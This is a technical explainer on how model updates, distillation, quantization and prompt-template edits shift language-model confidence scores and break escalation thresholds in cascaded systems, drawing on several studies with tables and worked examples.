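Many individual answers can change in an update even when average accuracy barely moves. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by only 0.6 percentage points, but 277 of the 951 answers that Llama 3 got right became wrong, and nearly as many wrong answers became right. Some of these questions were probably near-ties, where a tiny change in the weights is enough to change the answer.

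The system escalates flipped answers if the new model's confidence in them falls below the threshold; otherwise, users get the new errors. Sheng and Lu measured how well the new model's confidence separates flipped answers from those that stayed right. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro but only 0.57 to 0.68 on MATH, so a threshold would catch far fewer of the flips in hard math. On HumanEval it ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, but those figures are very uncertain because there were only 10 to 17 flips per update.

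### Why no signal predicts every flip

Sheng and Lu then tested whether other signals could improve on the new model's confidence. Some came from a single model, such as the gap between its top two logits. Others compared the two versions, including a measure called likelihood drift. To compute it, both versions score the text that the new model wrote:

drift = mean log-probability under the new model − mean log-probability under the old model

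If the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.90 under the new model and 0.60 under the old one, the drift is ln(0.90/0.60), or 0.41. A high value means the new model gives its answer a much higher probability than the old model does.

The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to predict flips from confidence alone, then added one signal at a time and checked the AUROC on held-out questions. Adding likelihood drift changed it by these amounts:

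| Update | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | −0.007 | +0.042 | +0.103 |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +0.079 | −0.012 | +0.069 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | +0.007 | +0.035 | +0.020 |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +0.059 | −0.112 | −0.023 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +0.055 | +0.215 | +0.075 |

Likelihood drift helped more often than not on these three benchmarks but did little on GSM8K, where confidence alone was usually enough. Combining several signals rarely beat using the best single signal.

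Sheng and Lu's hypothesis is that a multiple-choice answer depends on one decision, and confidence measures the model's certainty about that decision, while a program can fail because of an error anywhere in it, even if nearly all its tokens were highly probable. This doesn't explain why the same signal helps with one update and hurts with another.

On MMLU-Pro, the difference between the two versions' option probabilities identified flips with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00. The test included only questions that the old model had answered correctly, so any change of answer was a flip. An operator without labels doesn't know which questions those are, so the result is little use in practice.

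Confidence also predicts flips less well without labels. Over all MMLU-Pro questions, its AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because the old model also got many of the low-confidence questions wrong.

### Sending risky queries back to the old version

If a system can identify queries that are likely to flip, it can send them to the old model. Sheng and Lu call this selective fallback, and they tried it on three combinations of update and benchmark. In each, they ranked all queries by risk and used the old model's answers for the riskiest 10%.

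| Update and benchmark | Flips repaired, using confidence | Flips repaired, using a cross-version signal | Change in accuracy with the cross-version signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 40.0% | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 15.4% | 30.8% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 0.0% | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

Choosing queries at random would have repaired about 10% of the flips, so most of these rankings were informative. But accuracy barely improved, because going back to the old model also loses answers that only the new model gets right. In the second row, the gains and losses cancelled exactly.

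The only clear gain was on HumanEval, where the system repaired 5 of 17 flips. It also lost some right answers, so the net gain was about three problems out of 164. The researchers chose the signals after seeing the results, so an operator who has to choose them in advance might do worse.

Fallback also requires the operator to keep the old model running, which is impossible once a vendor shuts it down. The cross-version signals require both models to process each query. They also require access to token probabilities or internal activations, which rules out most commercial APIs.

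### Models that decide for themselves when to escalate

Some systems have no stored threshold because they ask the model whether to act or pass the decision to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make this choice. The tasks were to predict hotel cancellations, loan approvals, film preferences and whether people would find a comment toxic.

Each prompt described a case and gave the accuracy of a simple rule in similar cases, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rate at different levels of accuracy. The model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which the line crosses 50%.

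| Family | Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama | Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama | Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were always right. The thresholds of the two Qwen models differ by 25 percentage points, and those of the two GPT-5 models by 38. The larger model has the higher threshold in the Qwen pair but the lower one in the GPT-5 pair, so size doesn't predict which model's threshold is higher.

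The best threshold depends on the costs. If p is the probability that the prediction is right, acting costs (1 − p) × the cost of an error on average, while escalating always costs one human review. The two are equal at

p = 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error)

If an error costs four times as much as a review, the system should escalate cases where the model's confidence is below 75%. At that threshold, Qwen3.5-9B would act on too many doubtful cases, and GPT-5-nano would escalate many that it should handle itself.

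These comparisons cover different models in the same family, not successive versions of one model, so they don't show how much a routine update would move the threshold. A single number is also a crude summary, because some models' escalation rates rose and fell as accuracy increased. But replacing a model with another from the same family is a common way to cut costs, and with these models it would change the escalation policy without anyone editing a setting.

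Instructions can move the implicit threshold. Telling GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as escalating and letting it reason for longer raised its share of cost-optimal decisions from 64.7% to 87.1%. The same combination raised Qwen3.5-9B's share from 62.0% to 78.8%, though neither change alone made much difference for that model.

Fine-tuning worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the expected cost of acting before deciding, and it then chose correctly almost every time, including on a task it hadn't trained on. But it took the accuracy figure from the prompt. When the prompt didn't include one, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and the share of correct decisions fell to about 84%. When an error cost four times as much as a review, the share was 48% to 68%.

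### How distillation can copy certainty without knowledge

A model trained by distillation, called the student, can learn to sound just as certain as the teacher it imitates without knowing as much. This can happen when the teacher has information that the student lacks. Zhang and colleagues studied this in on-policy distillation, where the student trains on answers it wrote itself. In the methods they tested, the student and teacher are the same model, but the teacher also gets help, such as a correct solution in its prompt. Training works like this:

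1. The student sees only the question. It writes an answer and a line such as "Confidence: 0.85".
2. The teacher receives the question, the correct solution and the student's text. At each point in that text, it computes probabilities for the next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's at every token, including those in the confidence line.

With x for the question, z for the solution and y for the student's text, the training loss is

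Σₜ KL( p(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | x, z, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The two distributions differ only in that the teacher's depends on z.

If the student would get a question right in 3 out of 8 attempts, a calibrated confidence would be 0.375. The teacher has the solution, so it gives most of its probability to a confidence near 1.0, and the student learns to write that instead. The same process can sharpen the probabilities in the rest of the answer, because the teacher also has the solution when it predicts those tokens. This could raise scores based on log-probabilities too, but the paper's calibration results cover only stated confidence.

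To fix this, Zhang and colleagues replace the confidence figure before training on it. They have the student attempt each question eight times and use the share of correct answers as the target. They write this number into both the student's text and the teacher's prompt, and leave the rest of the training unchanged. With only one attempt, the target could only be 0 or 1, which would push the confidence back toward the extremes.

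The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions and on choosing the right software tool for a request. Ranking is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has higher confidence, so ties count as failures.

| Task | Training | Accuracy | Average confidence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | None | 31.0% | 0.897 | 0.307 |
| Chemistry | Standard distillation | 49.1% | 0.972 | 0.387 |
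| Chemistry | Corrected distillation | 50.0% | 0.382 | 0.599 |
| Tool use | None | 64.7% | 0.971 | 0.396 |
| Tool use | Standard distillation | 67.6% | 0.996 | 0.085 |
| Tool use | Corrected distillation | 70.6% | 0.699 | 0.555 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard distillation makes overconfidence worse. Average confidence rose, but in all eight of their comparisons with the original models, accuracy rose more, which narrowed the gap between them. Saturation is a bigger problem for a threshold. On tool use, nearly all the scores were tied close to 1, so the ranking measure fell to 0.085. On chemistry, the ranking improved slightly.

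A second round of training can further damage confidence scores. After distillation on chemistry and then on tool use, Qwen3-8B got 64.7% of the tool-use questions right, the same as before either round. But its ranking measure was 0.000, meaning no right answer had higher confidence than any wrong one. With the corrected method, the measure was 0.510.

The correction doesn't always carry over to new tasks. After corrected training on chemistry alone, Qwen3-8B was still overconfident on tool use, with an average confidence of 0.954 and an accuracy of 64.7%. An operator who adds a new type of query should therefore check the scores again.

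The researchers also compared Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. With standard distillation, average confidence was close to 1.0 at every size. With the correction, it rose as the models became more accurate. At first, the smallest models wrote their confidence in a readable format only 50% to 80% of the time, but corrected training raised this to over 90% within 100 steps.

The corrected 0.6-billion-parameter model's average confidence was about 0.3, but about 58% of its answers were right. Zhang and colleagues say this confidence faithfully reflects the model's limits, but the model is underconfident. An operator who set the threshold at 0.5, expecting calibrated scores, would probably escalate many right answers. A lower threshold tuned on a labelled set might work well if the scores rank right answers above wrong ones reliably enough. The researchers suggest using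 small models like this at the front of a cascade but leave testing such a system's costs and accuracy to future work.

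## What quantization does to confidence scores

Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 instead of 16. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) compared compressed models with the originals and found that accuracy stayed within 1% for most quantization methods, tasks and models. But many answers had flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and these flips largely cancelled out. Even with Llama 2 70B, a large model for its time, 3% to 8% of answers flipped at 4 bits. Confidence scores can shift too, including when the answer stays the same.

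### From rounded weights to shifted scores

A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. If the weights in one group lie between −0.8 and 0.7 and the 16 values are spaced 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.137 rounds to 0.1, and no weight moves by more than 0.05. With 8 bits there are 256 values, about 0.006 apart, and no weight moves by more than 0.003.

Each layer of the model multiplies its inputs by thousands of weights and adds up the products. Quantization rounds the weights, and many of the rounding errors cancel in these sums. The rest pass through the later layers and shift the score of every answer option. The shift differs from query to query because each error is multiplied by an input that depends on the query. Quantization is therefore unlikely to cause a pure scale shift.

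GPTQ, a widely used method, limits the damage by running sample text, called the quantizer text, through the model and choosing rounded weights that keep each layer's output on that text close to the original. AWQ, another common method, also uses quantizer text, but NF4, a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced values, doesn't need any.

### Why answers with small margins flip

Let sₖ be the score (logit) of option k before quantization and δₖ the amount by which quantization changes it. The margin γ is the gap between the top option's score and the runner-up's. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, give a simple condition:

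if |δₖ| < γ/2 for every option k, the top answer stays the same

To prove it, call the top option i and pick any other option k. Option i starts at least γ ahead, so after quantization its lead is

(sᵢ − sₖ) + δᵢ − δₖ > γ − γ/2 − γ/2 = 0

In the worst case, the top score falls by almost half the margin and another rises by almost half, and the top option is still ahead. With only two options, the margin follows directly from the confidence:

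| Confidence | Margin | Each score can safely move by up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.47 |

If no score moves by more than η, only answers with a margin of 2η or less can flip. A task with few near-ties should therefore have few flips, and *Accuracy is Not All You Need* found fewer flips on easier tasks.

Entropy is a less direct guide to which answers are fragile. *Precision on Demand* (2026), which studies switching a small model to higher-precision weights when it is uncertain, points out that two tokens can be nearly tied while entropy is only moderate. For example, entropy is much lower when two tokens are equally likely than when ten are, though the top tokens are tied in both cases.

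An operator can estimate the number of flips without labels by running both versions on the same queries. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), the flip rate across nine families of compression methods was about equal to the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the options' probabilities. An average distance of 0.05 would mean about 5% of answers flip.

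The margin condition can also serve as a check while the system is running. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) does this for document search, where the options are documents:

1. Run both versions on a sample of unlabelled queries.
2. For each query, take the quantized model's top document and record the most that quantization raised its score relative to any other document's.
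3. Store a high quantile of these values, such as the 95th percentile.
4. In use, trust the quantized model's top document only if its lead over the second is at least the stored value.

A result that differs between the two versions can pass this check only if quantization raised its relative score by more than the stored value, which should happen on at most about 5% of similar queries. A result that passes could still be wrong, because the check shows only that the two versions probably agree.

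### How confidence can move without a flip

Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that gives two options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, while its quantized version gives them 0.95 and 0.05. An accuracy test would show no difference, but a system with a threshold of 0.80 now accepts an answer it used to escalate.

The example is hypothetical and extreme. The gap between the two scores grows from 0.04 to 2.94, so at least one score moved by far more than half the original margin. The answer stays the same only because the change favors it, and a change of the same size in the other direction would have flipped it.

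Confidence can change a lot even when the half-margin condition holds. If an answer starts with a confidence of 0.80, shifts of less than half its margin can leave that confidence anywhere between 0.50 and 0.94.

Many answers that are in no danger of flipping can still cross a threshold. With two options, a confidence threshold of 0.80 corresponds to a margin of 1.39 between their scores. An answer with a confidence of 0.85 has a margin of 1.73, only 0.35 more. If its score falls by 0.18 and the other option's rises by 0.18, the system escalates it. Flipping the answer would take a shift of about 0.87 in each score.

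Answer flips caused by small score shifts may not matter to a cascade. If no score moves by more than 0.5, an answer can flip only if its confidence was at most 0.73, and the new answer's confidence is also at most 0.73. A cascade with a threshold of 0.80 would escalate the query both before and after quantization.

### What happened to average confidence

An early study by Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024), *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, used GPTQ to quantize 13 models to 4 bits and tested them on six sets of commonsense questions. The table shows results for the models with about 7 billion parameters on HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a text:

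| Model | Average confidence in the chosen answer | Average confidence in the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 96.3% → 96.3% | 46.2% → 45.2% |
| OPT | 96.5% → 96.5% | 50.4% → 49.8% |
| Mistral | 96.9% → 96.9% | 61.1% → 59.7% |
| LLaMA | 96.8% → 96.5% | 56.8% → 53.7% |

The fall in the last column was statistically significant for all four models. But a threshold uses the confidence in the chosen answer instead, because the true answer is unknown when the system runs. That confidence hardly changed on average.

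Proskurina and colleagues also grouped the HellaSwag questions by the original model's confidence and found the largest changes where that confidence was lowest. Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. With two options, widening the gap between their scores by 0.2 raises a confidence of 0.50 to 0.55, but 0.95 only to 0.96.

Quantization usually increased calibration error. For LLaMA on HellaSwag, for example, the error rose by about 4 points from 37.8. The error sometimes fell, including by 3.5 points for the smallest OPT model on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions.

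In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) tested five models of 3 to 7 billion parameters at 4 and 8 bits. Average confidence changed little in most cases, and calibration improved about as often as it got worse. They conclude that quantization generally has a minor effect on both.

There were exceptions at 4 bits. Mistral-7B's average confidence fell by 10% on HellaSwag, and Llama-2-7B's fell by 11% on questions about everyday physics and 13% on a test of recognizing toxic comments. Llama's accuracy on the toxic comments also fell, by 14%, so its lower confidence there was appropriate. Singh and Sajjad report no such drop in accuracy for Mistral on HellaSwag, so a threshold tuned on the original Mistral would probably have escalated many more correct answers. An operator usually runs one model on one task, so a good average over many models is limited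 evidence that the operator's own threshold will still work.

Quantizing to 8 bits usually preserves accuracy better than quantizing to 4, but not always. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found almost no loss of accuracy with 8-bit GPTQ. At 4 bits, the change on multiple-choice questions ranged from 0 to −19.7%, and neither a model's size nor its medical training predicted the loss. In Singh and Sajjad's tests, however, the 8-bit version of Phi-2 lost 17% of its accuracy at classifying film reviews.

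### How averages can hide individual changes

Yang and colleagues compared eight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters to their 4-bit versions on nine datasets, for 72 model-dataset combinations. In the table, margin is the difference between the top two probabilities.

| Method and quantizer text | Accuracy worse | ECE worse | Average shift in confidence | Average change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
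| NF4, none | 85% | 67% | 0.019 | 0.138 |
| GPTQ, random questions | 83% | 61% | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| GPTQ, Wikipedia text | 76% | 58% | 0.058 | 0.190 |
| GPTQ, web text | 83% | 65% | 0.049 | 0.181 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) got worse in 58% to 67% of combinations. With NF4, the margin changed seven times as much as the confidence. Some of this difference is expected, because with two options the margin changes twice as much as the confidence. The remaining difference suggests that confidence rose on some questions and fell on others, and that these changes largely cancelled out in the average.

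On the six datasets of ordinary multiple-choice questions, NF4 also changed nearly 14% of the answers, though accuracy fell by only about 3 points, from 72.3% to 69.5%.

Quantization also narrowed the gap between the average confidence of right and wrong answers. On those six datasets, the gap shrank from 0.135 to between 0.119 and 0.125, depending on the method. On the other three, it shrank from 0.113 to between 0.105 and 0.112. This could mean the ranking got worse, but flatter scores alone would also narrow the gap.

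Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*. They asked Mistral-7B to choose among three diagnoses for each of 300 written descriptions of mouth lesions, first at 16 bits and then at 4 bits with AWQ.

| Source of the score | Measure | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option probabilities | AUROC | 98.1 | 93.5 |
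| Option probabilities | ECE | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Option probabilities | Average entropy | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Stated confidence | AUROC | 64.1 | 68.3 |
| Stated confidence | ECE | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Average entropy stayed the same while the option probabilities became clearly less reliable, so an operator who monitored only the average would have missed the change. Stated confidence hardly changed, but it was much worse to begin with. The AUROC probably measures how well the scores separate the three diagnoses rather than right answers from wrong ones, so it is only an indirect guide to ranking quality. The test covers only one model on a small set of synthetic cases.

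### Which measurements a threshold depends on

These results can be read as reassuring, because average confidence seldom moves much and the largest changes affect answers the system would escalate anyway. This argument is fair when shifts are small, because answers close to the threshold are nearly interchangeable. Suppose 20 answers just above the threshold trade places with 20 just below it. If 18% of the first group and 22% of the second are wrong, the system accepts only about one more error.

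Score shifts are worrying when they are large or mostly in one direction. If quantization raises most scores near the threshold, the acceptance rate rises. If it raises a few answers' scores from 0.51 to 0.95, the system accepts answers that are little better than guesses, while average confidence and the acceptance rate hardly change.

To tell these cases apart, an operator who replays the same queries through both versions should check how far each score moves, as well as how many answers cross the threshold.

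ECE and AUROC are too broad for this because they cover the whole range of scores. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) tests whether disagreement between quantized copies of a model reveals its errors. It uses narrower measures, such as accuracy on the 50% or 80% of questions with the most confident answers, and a partial AUROC limited to cut-offs that flag at most 20% of the correct answers. An operator who accepts 70% of queries could compare accuracy on the most confident 70% before and after quantization. This would show a loss of ranking quality, but not whether the old threshold still accepts 70%.

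### Differences between topics

Developers of a system that handles several topics may also want to know whether confidence remains more reliable on some than on others. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, gave Llama-3-8B the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and at roughly 5 bits per weight. The confidence score was the mean log-probability of the answer.

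| Topic | AUROC, 16-bit | AUROC, 5-bit | M-ratio, 16-bit | M-ratio, 5-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.680 | 0.710 | 1.54 | 0.61 |
| History | 0.672 | 0.669 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Geography | 0.668 | 0.629 | 0.80 | 1.21 |
| Science | 0.643 | 0.619 | 1.44 | 1.35 |

The topics ranked in the same order by AUROC both times. By M-ratio, which measures the quality of the confidence scores adjusted for task difficulty, arts fell from first place to last. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between the two M-ratio orders. The ranks in the table give −0.20, but neither value indicates that the orders agree.

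Cacioli attributes the reordering to M-ratio's adjustment for task performance. M-ratio divides by a performance score that changed by different amounts on different topics, and the ratio is unstable when that score is low, as it was for science. AUROC is therefore the better measure here.

The matching AUROC order is weak evidence of stability, though. Four topics would fall into the same order by chance one time in 24, and history and geography were only 0.004 apart at 16 bits. The model also sampled its answers at temperature 1, so some of the differences may be random. Anyone using a separate threshold for each topic would still need to check each one, because the scores can change while the order stays the same.

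### When quantization improves calibration

Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, found many improvements in vision-language models such as CLIP, which classify images rather than write text. The models compare an image with a caption for each possible label, multiply each similarity by a number called the logit scale, and convert the results into probabilities.

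The researchers applied 16 quantization methods to 10 models. Among 20,160 test runs with 8-bit weights and activations, calibration improved in nearly 40%, and both calibration and accuracy improved in 8.5%. The effect on calibration seemed to depend on the training data. Models trained on carefully selected images often became better calibrated, while expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 49% in models trained on LAION, a large, noisy collection from the web.

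When the researchers quantized models without further training, the old logit scale usually no longer suited the new similarities. Retuning the scale, a single number, on a small sample cut average ECE to 1.1%, compared with 6.9% for the original models. That comparison favors the quantized models, because the originals were not retuned on the same sample. Still, the drop suggests that the outdated scale caused much of the damage to calibration. Retuning moves the scores again, so a threshold set before it would still need checking.

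### Doubt-preserving quantization

Yang and colleagues try to protect confidence scores during quantization by changing the quantizer text. Their method, doubt-preserving quantization (DPQ), works like this:

1. Run the full-precision model on a pool of sample questions and record its option probabilities.
2. Give each question a doubt score of 1 − (p₁ − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities.
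3. Pick the questions with the highest doubt scores.
4. Mix them with ordinary text or random questions to make 128 samples.
5. Run GPTQ as usual with this mixture.

A question with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 has a doubt score of 0.98, and one with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 has a score of 0.10. The method makes GPTQ preserve the model's behavior on near-ties, where small errors can change the answer. It doesn't make the quantized model slower.

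The best mixture of near-ties and ordinary text for the quantizer depends on the use. If near-ties make up a share θ of the cases that matter to an operator and a share r of the quantizer text, and near-ties and ordinary text don't overlap, the total variation distance between the two mixtures is |θ − r|. For any error measure between 0 and 1, the average error on the operator's cases can differ from that on the quantizer text by at most this distance. The limit is tightest when r = θ, so no single mixture suits every operator, but the bound doesn't guarantee that r = θ gives the best results.

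The researchers tested this on two kinds of task. In SQuAD2, the model decides whether a passage contains the answer to a question, so it must recognize when it can't answer. The other six datasets contain ordinary multiple-choice questions. The table shows how often the 4-bit model made the same choice as the original:

| Quantizer text | SQuAD2 | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| 75% high-doubt questions | 85.0% | 81.8% |
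| 50% high-doubt questions | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| Questions with high entropy | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Questions with low confidence | 80.3% | 83.6% |
| Random task questions | 82.4% | 83.6% |

The 75% mixture did best on SQuAD2 and worst on multiple choice. Raising the share of doubtful questions to 100% lowered agreement on SQuAD2 to 80.8%, so the ordinary text helps too. On multiple choice, NF4, which uses no quantizer text, agreed with the original 86.4% of the time, more often than any of these mixtures.

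Much of the gain on SQuAD2 came from using questions instead of Wikipedia text. Agreement was 74.5% with Wikipedia text, 82.7% with random questions and 85.0% with the best DPQ mixture. Llama-3.2-1B had a large effect on these averages. Without it, agreement for the 75% mixture rises to 93.6%, and the best recipes differ by about one percentage point or less. The rise implies that Llama-3.2-1B made the same choice as its original only about a quarter of the time.

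Other results suggest that improving one task can harm another. In the clinical benchmark study, changing the text given to the quantizer recovered accuracy on one set of medical questions but lowered it further on another for four of the five models. The quantization method also matters. When Yang and colleagues used AWQ on SQuAD2, Wikipedia text gave the best accuracy and calibration.

For a cascade with a threshold of 0.80, the questions to protect may be those with confidence near 0.80 rather than near-ties. DPQ could in principle select them with a different doubt score, but Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

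### Why temperature scaling can't undo a flip

Temperature scaling divides all the option scores by the same positive number T, so it doesn't change the top answer. If quantization has made B the top answer instead of A, no value of T will make A the top answer again.

Yang and colleagues confirmed that fitting a temperature improved ECE but left accuracy and agreement with the original model unchanged. More flexible corrections can change answers, but those they tried moved the model's answers further from the original's. On the multiple-choice datasets, one correction raised accuracy from 68.3% to 70.3% but lowered agreement from 82.5% to 77.7%.

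*TempQuant* (2026) shows that a lower temperature moves the probabilities back toward the original when quantization has only flattened them, but makes the model more certain of the wrong token when quantization has changed the top token. The best temperature also depends on how the operator measures the difference between the original and quantized models. For a 3-bit model, it was 1.09 to 1.22 by one standard measure and 0.15 to 0.20 by another.

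A temperature fitted before quantization can become outdated. *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) fitted one to the medical model BioMistral at each precision and got 1.67 at 16 and 8 bits and 1.44 at 4 bits. For a two-option question with a raw confidence of 0.90, the 16-bit temperature gives 0.79 and the 4-bit one gives 0.82, so only the second passes a 0.80 threshold. Each fit used only 200 examples, and the paper warns against treating its ECE differences as reliable.

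### Tests of a threshold kept after quantization

None of these studies tunes an escalation threshold on a full-precision model, applies it unchanged to the quantized version and reports the new acceptance rate and the error rate among accepted outputs. The closest evidence comes from related cut-offs.

The SQuAD2 test in the study by Yang and colleagues has a fixed cut-off of 0.5, above which the model calls a question answerable. With Wikipedia as the quantizer text, the share of questions the 4-bit models called answerable differed from the original by an average of 23 percentage points. With the best DPQ mixture, the average difference was 10 points, or about 1 point without Llama-3.2-1B. A fixed cut-off can therefore fail badly on one model and work well on most others. But nobody tuned this cut-off to control errors, and at 0.5 even a small shift in probability can change the answer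 when the two options are nearly tied.

*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) fits conformal cut-offs under one combination of temperature and precision and applies them under another. Coverage stayed close to its target when the settings matched, but in the worst mismatch it fell below the target for all eight models on all four datasets. However, the mismatched settings could differ in temperature as well as precision, and the paper concludes that a low temperature when the cut-offs were applied was enough to cause the problem at any precision. The result is a good reason to refit cut-offs after changing settings, but it doesn't isolate the effect of quantization.

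A theorem in *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets* (2026) suggests that an old cut-off might be fairly safe if few scores lie near it. In that case, keeping the cut-off can reduce coverage by only a limited amount, though the theorem concerns scores computed from compressed messages, not quantized weights. The same logic applies to an escalation threshold. If no confidence score moves by more than 0.03, only answers within 0.03 of the threshold can cross it, though that may be many answers if the scores cluster on a few values.

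*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) refits the cut-off at each precision. The error rate it controls stayed below the 10% limit for all three models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. But the 4-bit version of one model, Gemma, had less certain scores, so the system answered fewer questions. In a cascade, those extra abstentions would mean more escalations and a higher bill.

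## Prompt templates and stated confidence

An operator can also change the scores without changing the model by editing the prompt template. Some edits lead the model to a different answer with its own score, while others change only the score of the same answer. An accuracy test can reveal only changes in the answer.

### Template bias

In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Tony Zhao and colleagues showed that a prompt's format, along with the choice and order of its examples, could bias GPT-3 toward particular answers whatever the question. They proposed a correction called contextual calibration:

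1. Put a meaningless input, such as "N/A", in the slot where the real text goes.
2. Record the probability the model gives to each option. Any preference here comes from the template.
3. Divide the probabilities for each real input by these values, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a template asks whether a film review is positive or negative, and the model gives "positive" 0.70 and "negative" 0.30 when the review is "N/A".

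| Review | Raw answer and score | Corrected answer and score |
|---|---|---|
| A | positive, 0.90 | positive, 0.79 |
| B | negative, 0.90 | negative, 0.95 |
| C | positive, 0.60 | negative, 0.61 |

For review A, the calculation is 0.90/0.70 = 1.29 and 0.10/0.30 = 0.33, which rescale to 0.79 and 0.21. Reviews A and B started with the same score, but only B passes a threshold of 0.80 after the correction. Template bias raises the scores of answers the template favors and lowers the others, so it is not a pure scale shift. It can also change the answer, as in review C. A new template has its own bias, so the operator would have to measure the correction again.

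### The same answer in different contexts

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, isolated the changes that affect only the score. Their method works like this:

1. Ask a model for a short answer and the probability that it is correct. Keep the answer, the stated probability and a label for whether the answer is right.
2. Place the same answer after a different prompt, and compute the probability the model gives to each of the answer's tokens there. The model writes nothing new.
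3. Take the geometric mean of those probabilities as the token score.
4. Repeat with other prompts and compare the scores.

The answer and its label never change, so any difference in the token score must come from the text in front of the answer.

The study tested five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Each of the 20 combinations of model and question set had 734 to 1,155 questions, and the table shows averages over all 20.

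| Text before the answer | Token score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The question, then "Answer:", both in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The question in the user's message, "Answer:" at the start of the reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| The original prompt, with "Guess:" at the start of the reply | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Given these averages, a threshold of 0.50 would accept at most 30% of the answers in the first context, because a larger share of scores at or above 0.50 would push the average above 0.149. It would accept at least 46% of the same answers in the last context, because a smaller share would keep the average below 0.732.

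The ranking of the answers by confidence also changed. AUROC was higher in the last context than in the first for all 20 combinations, and a scale shift can't change AUROC. A new cut-off on the first set of scores could restore the acceptance rate, but it wouldn't accept the same answers.

### Which words matter

Kim and Kang then built up the original prompt one part at a time, with "Guess:" at the start of the reply throughout.

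| Prompt | Token score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.229 | 0.611 |
| With an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.582 | 0.719 |
| With the rest of the output format | 0.663 | 0.759 |
| With the request for a probability | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The instruction to give only a short guess had the largest effect. A likely reason is that a chat model usually answers a bare question in a full sentence, so a name on its own is an improbable way to begin unless the prompt includes this instruction.

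The last step looks like a scale shift, since the average rose by 0.07 and the ranking stayed the same. If an operator adds a confidence question to a working template just to log the replies, a system with a threshold on log-probabilities could accept more answers than before.

But the same edit had a different effect when the reply began with "Answer:" instead. Adding the request for a probability barely changed the average score, from 0.608 to 0.612, but lowered AUROC from 0.742 to 0.709. The one-word label determined whether the edit changed the scale of the scores or made their ranking worse, so an operator can't easily predict an edit's effect on the scores from its text.

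### Other measurement choices

Kim and Kang mainly aimed to compare token scores with verbalized confidence. For each combination of choices, which they call axes, they computed the gap between the two kinds of score in calibration error and in AUROC. They then changed one choice at a time to see how much the gap changed.

| Axis | Movement of the ECE gap | Movement of the AUROC gap |
|---|---|---|
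| Text before the answer | 0.287 | 0.189 |
| Rule for marking answers correct | 0.181 | 0.033 |
| Way of combining token probabilities | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| Formula for calibration error | 0.005 to 0.027 | not applicable |

When only the question came before the answer, the gap between the two methods averaged 0.304 in ECE and 0.145 in AUROC. Changing the text therefore shifted the gap by about as much as its original size. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the change reversed which method was better calibrated, by a margin too large to attribute to chance.

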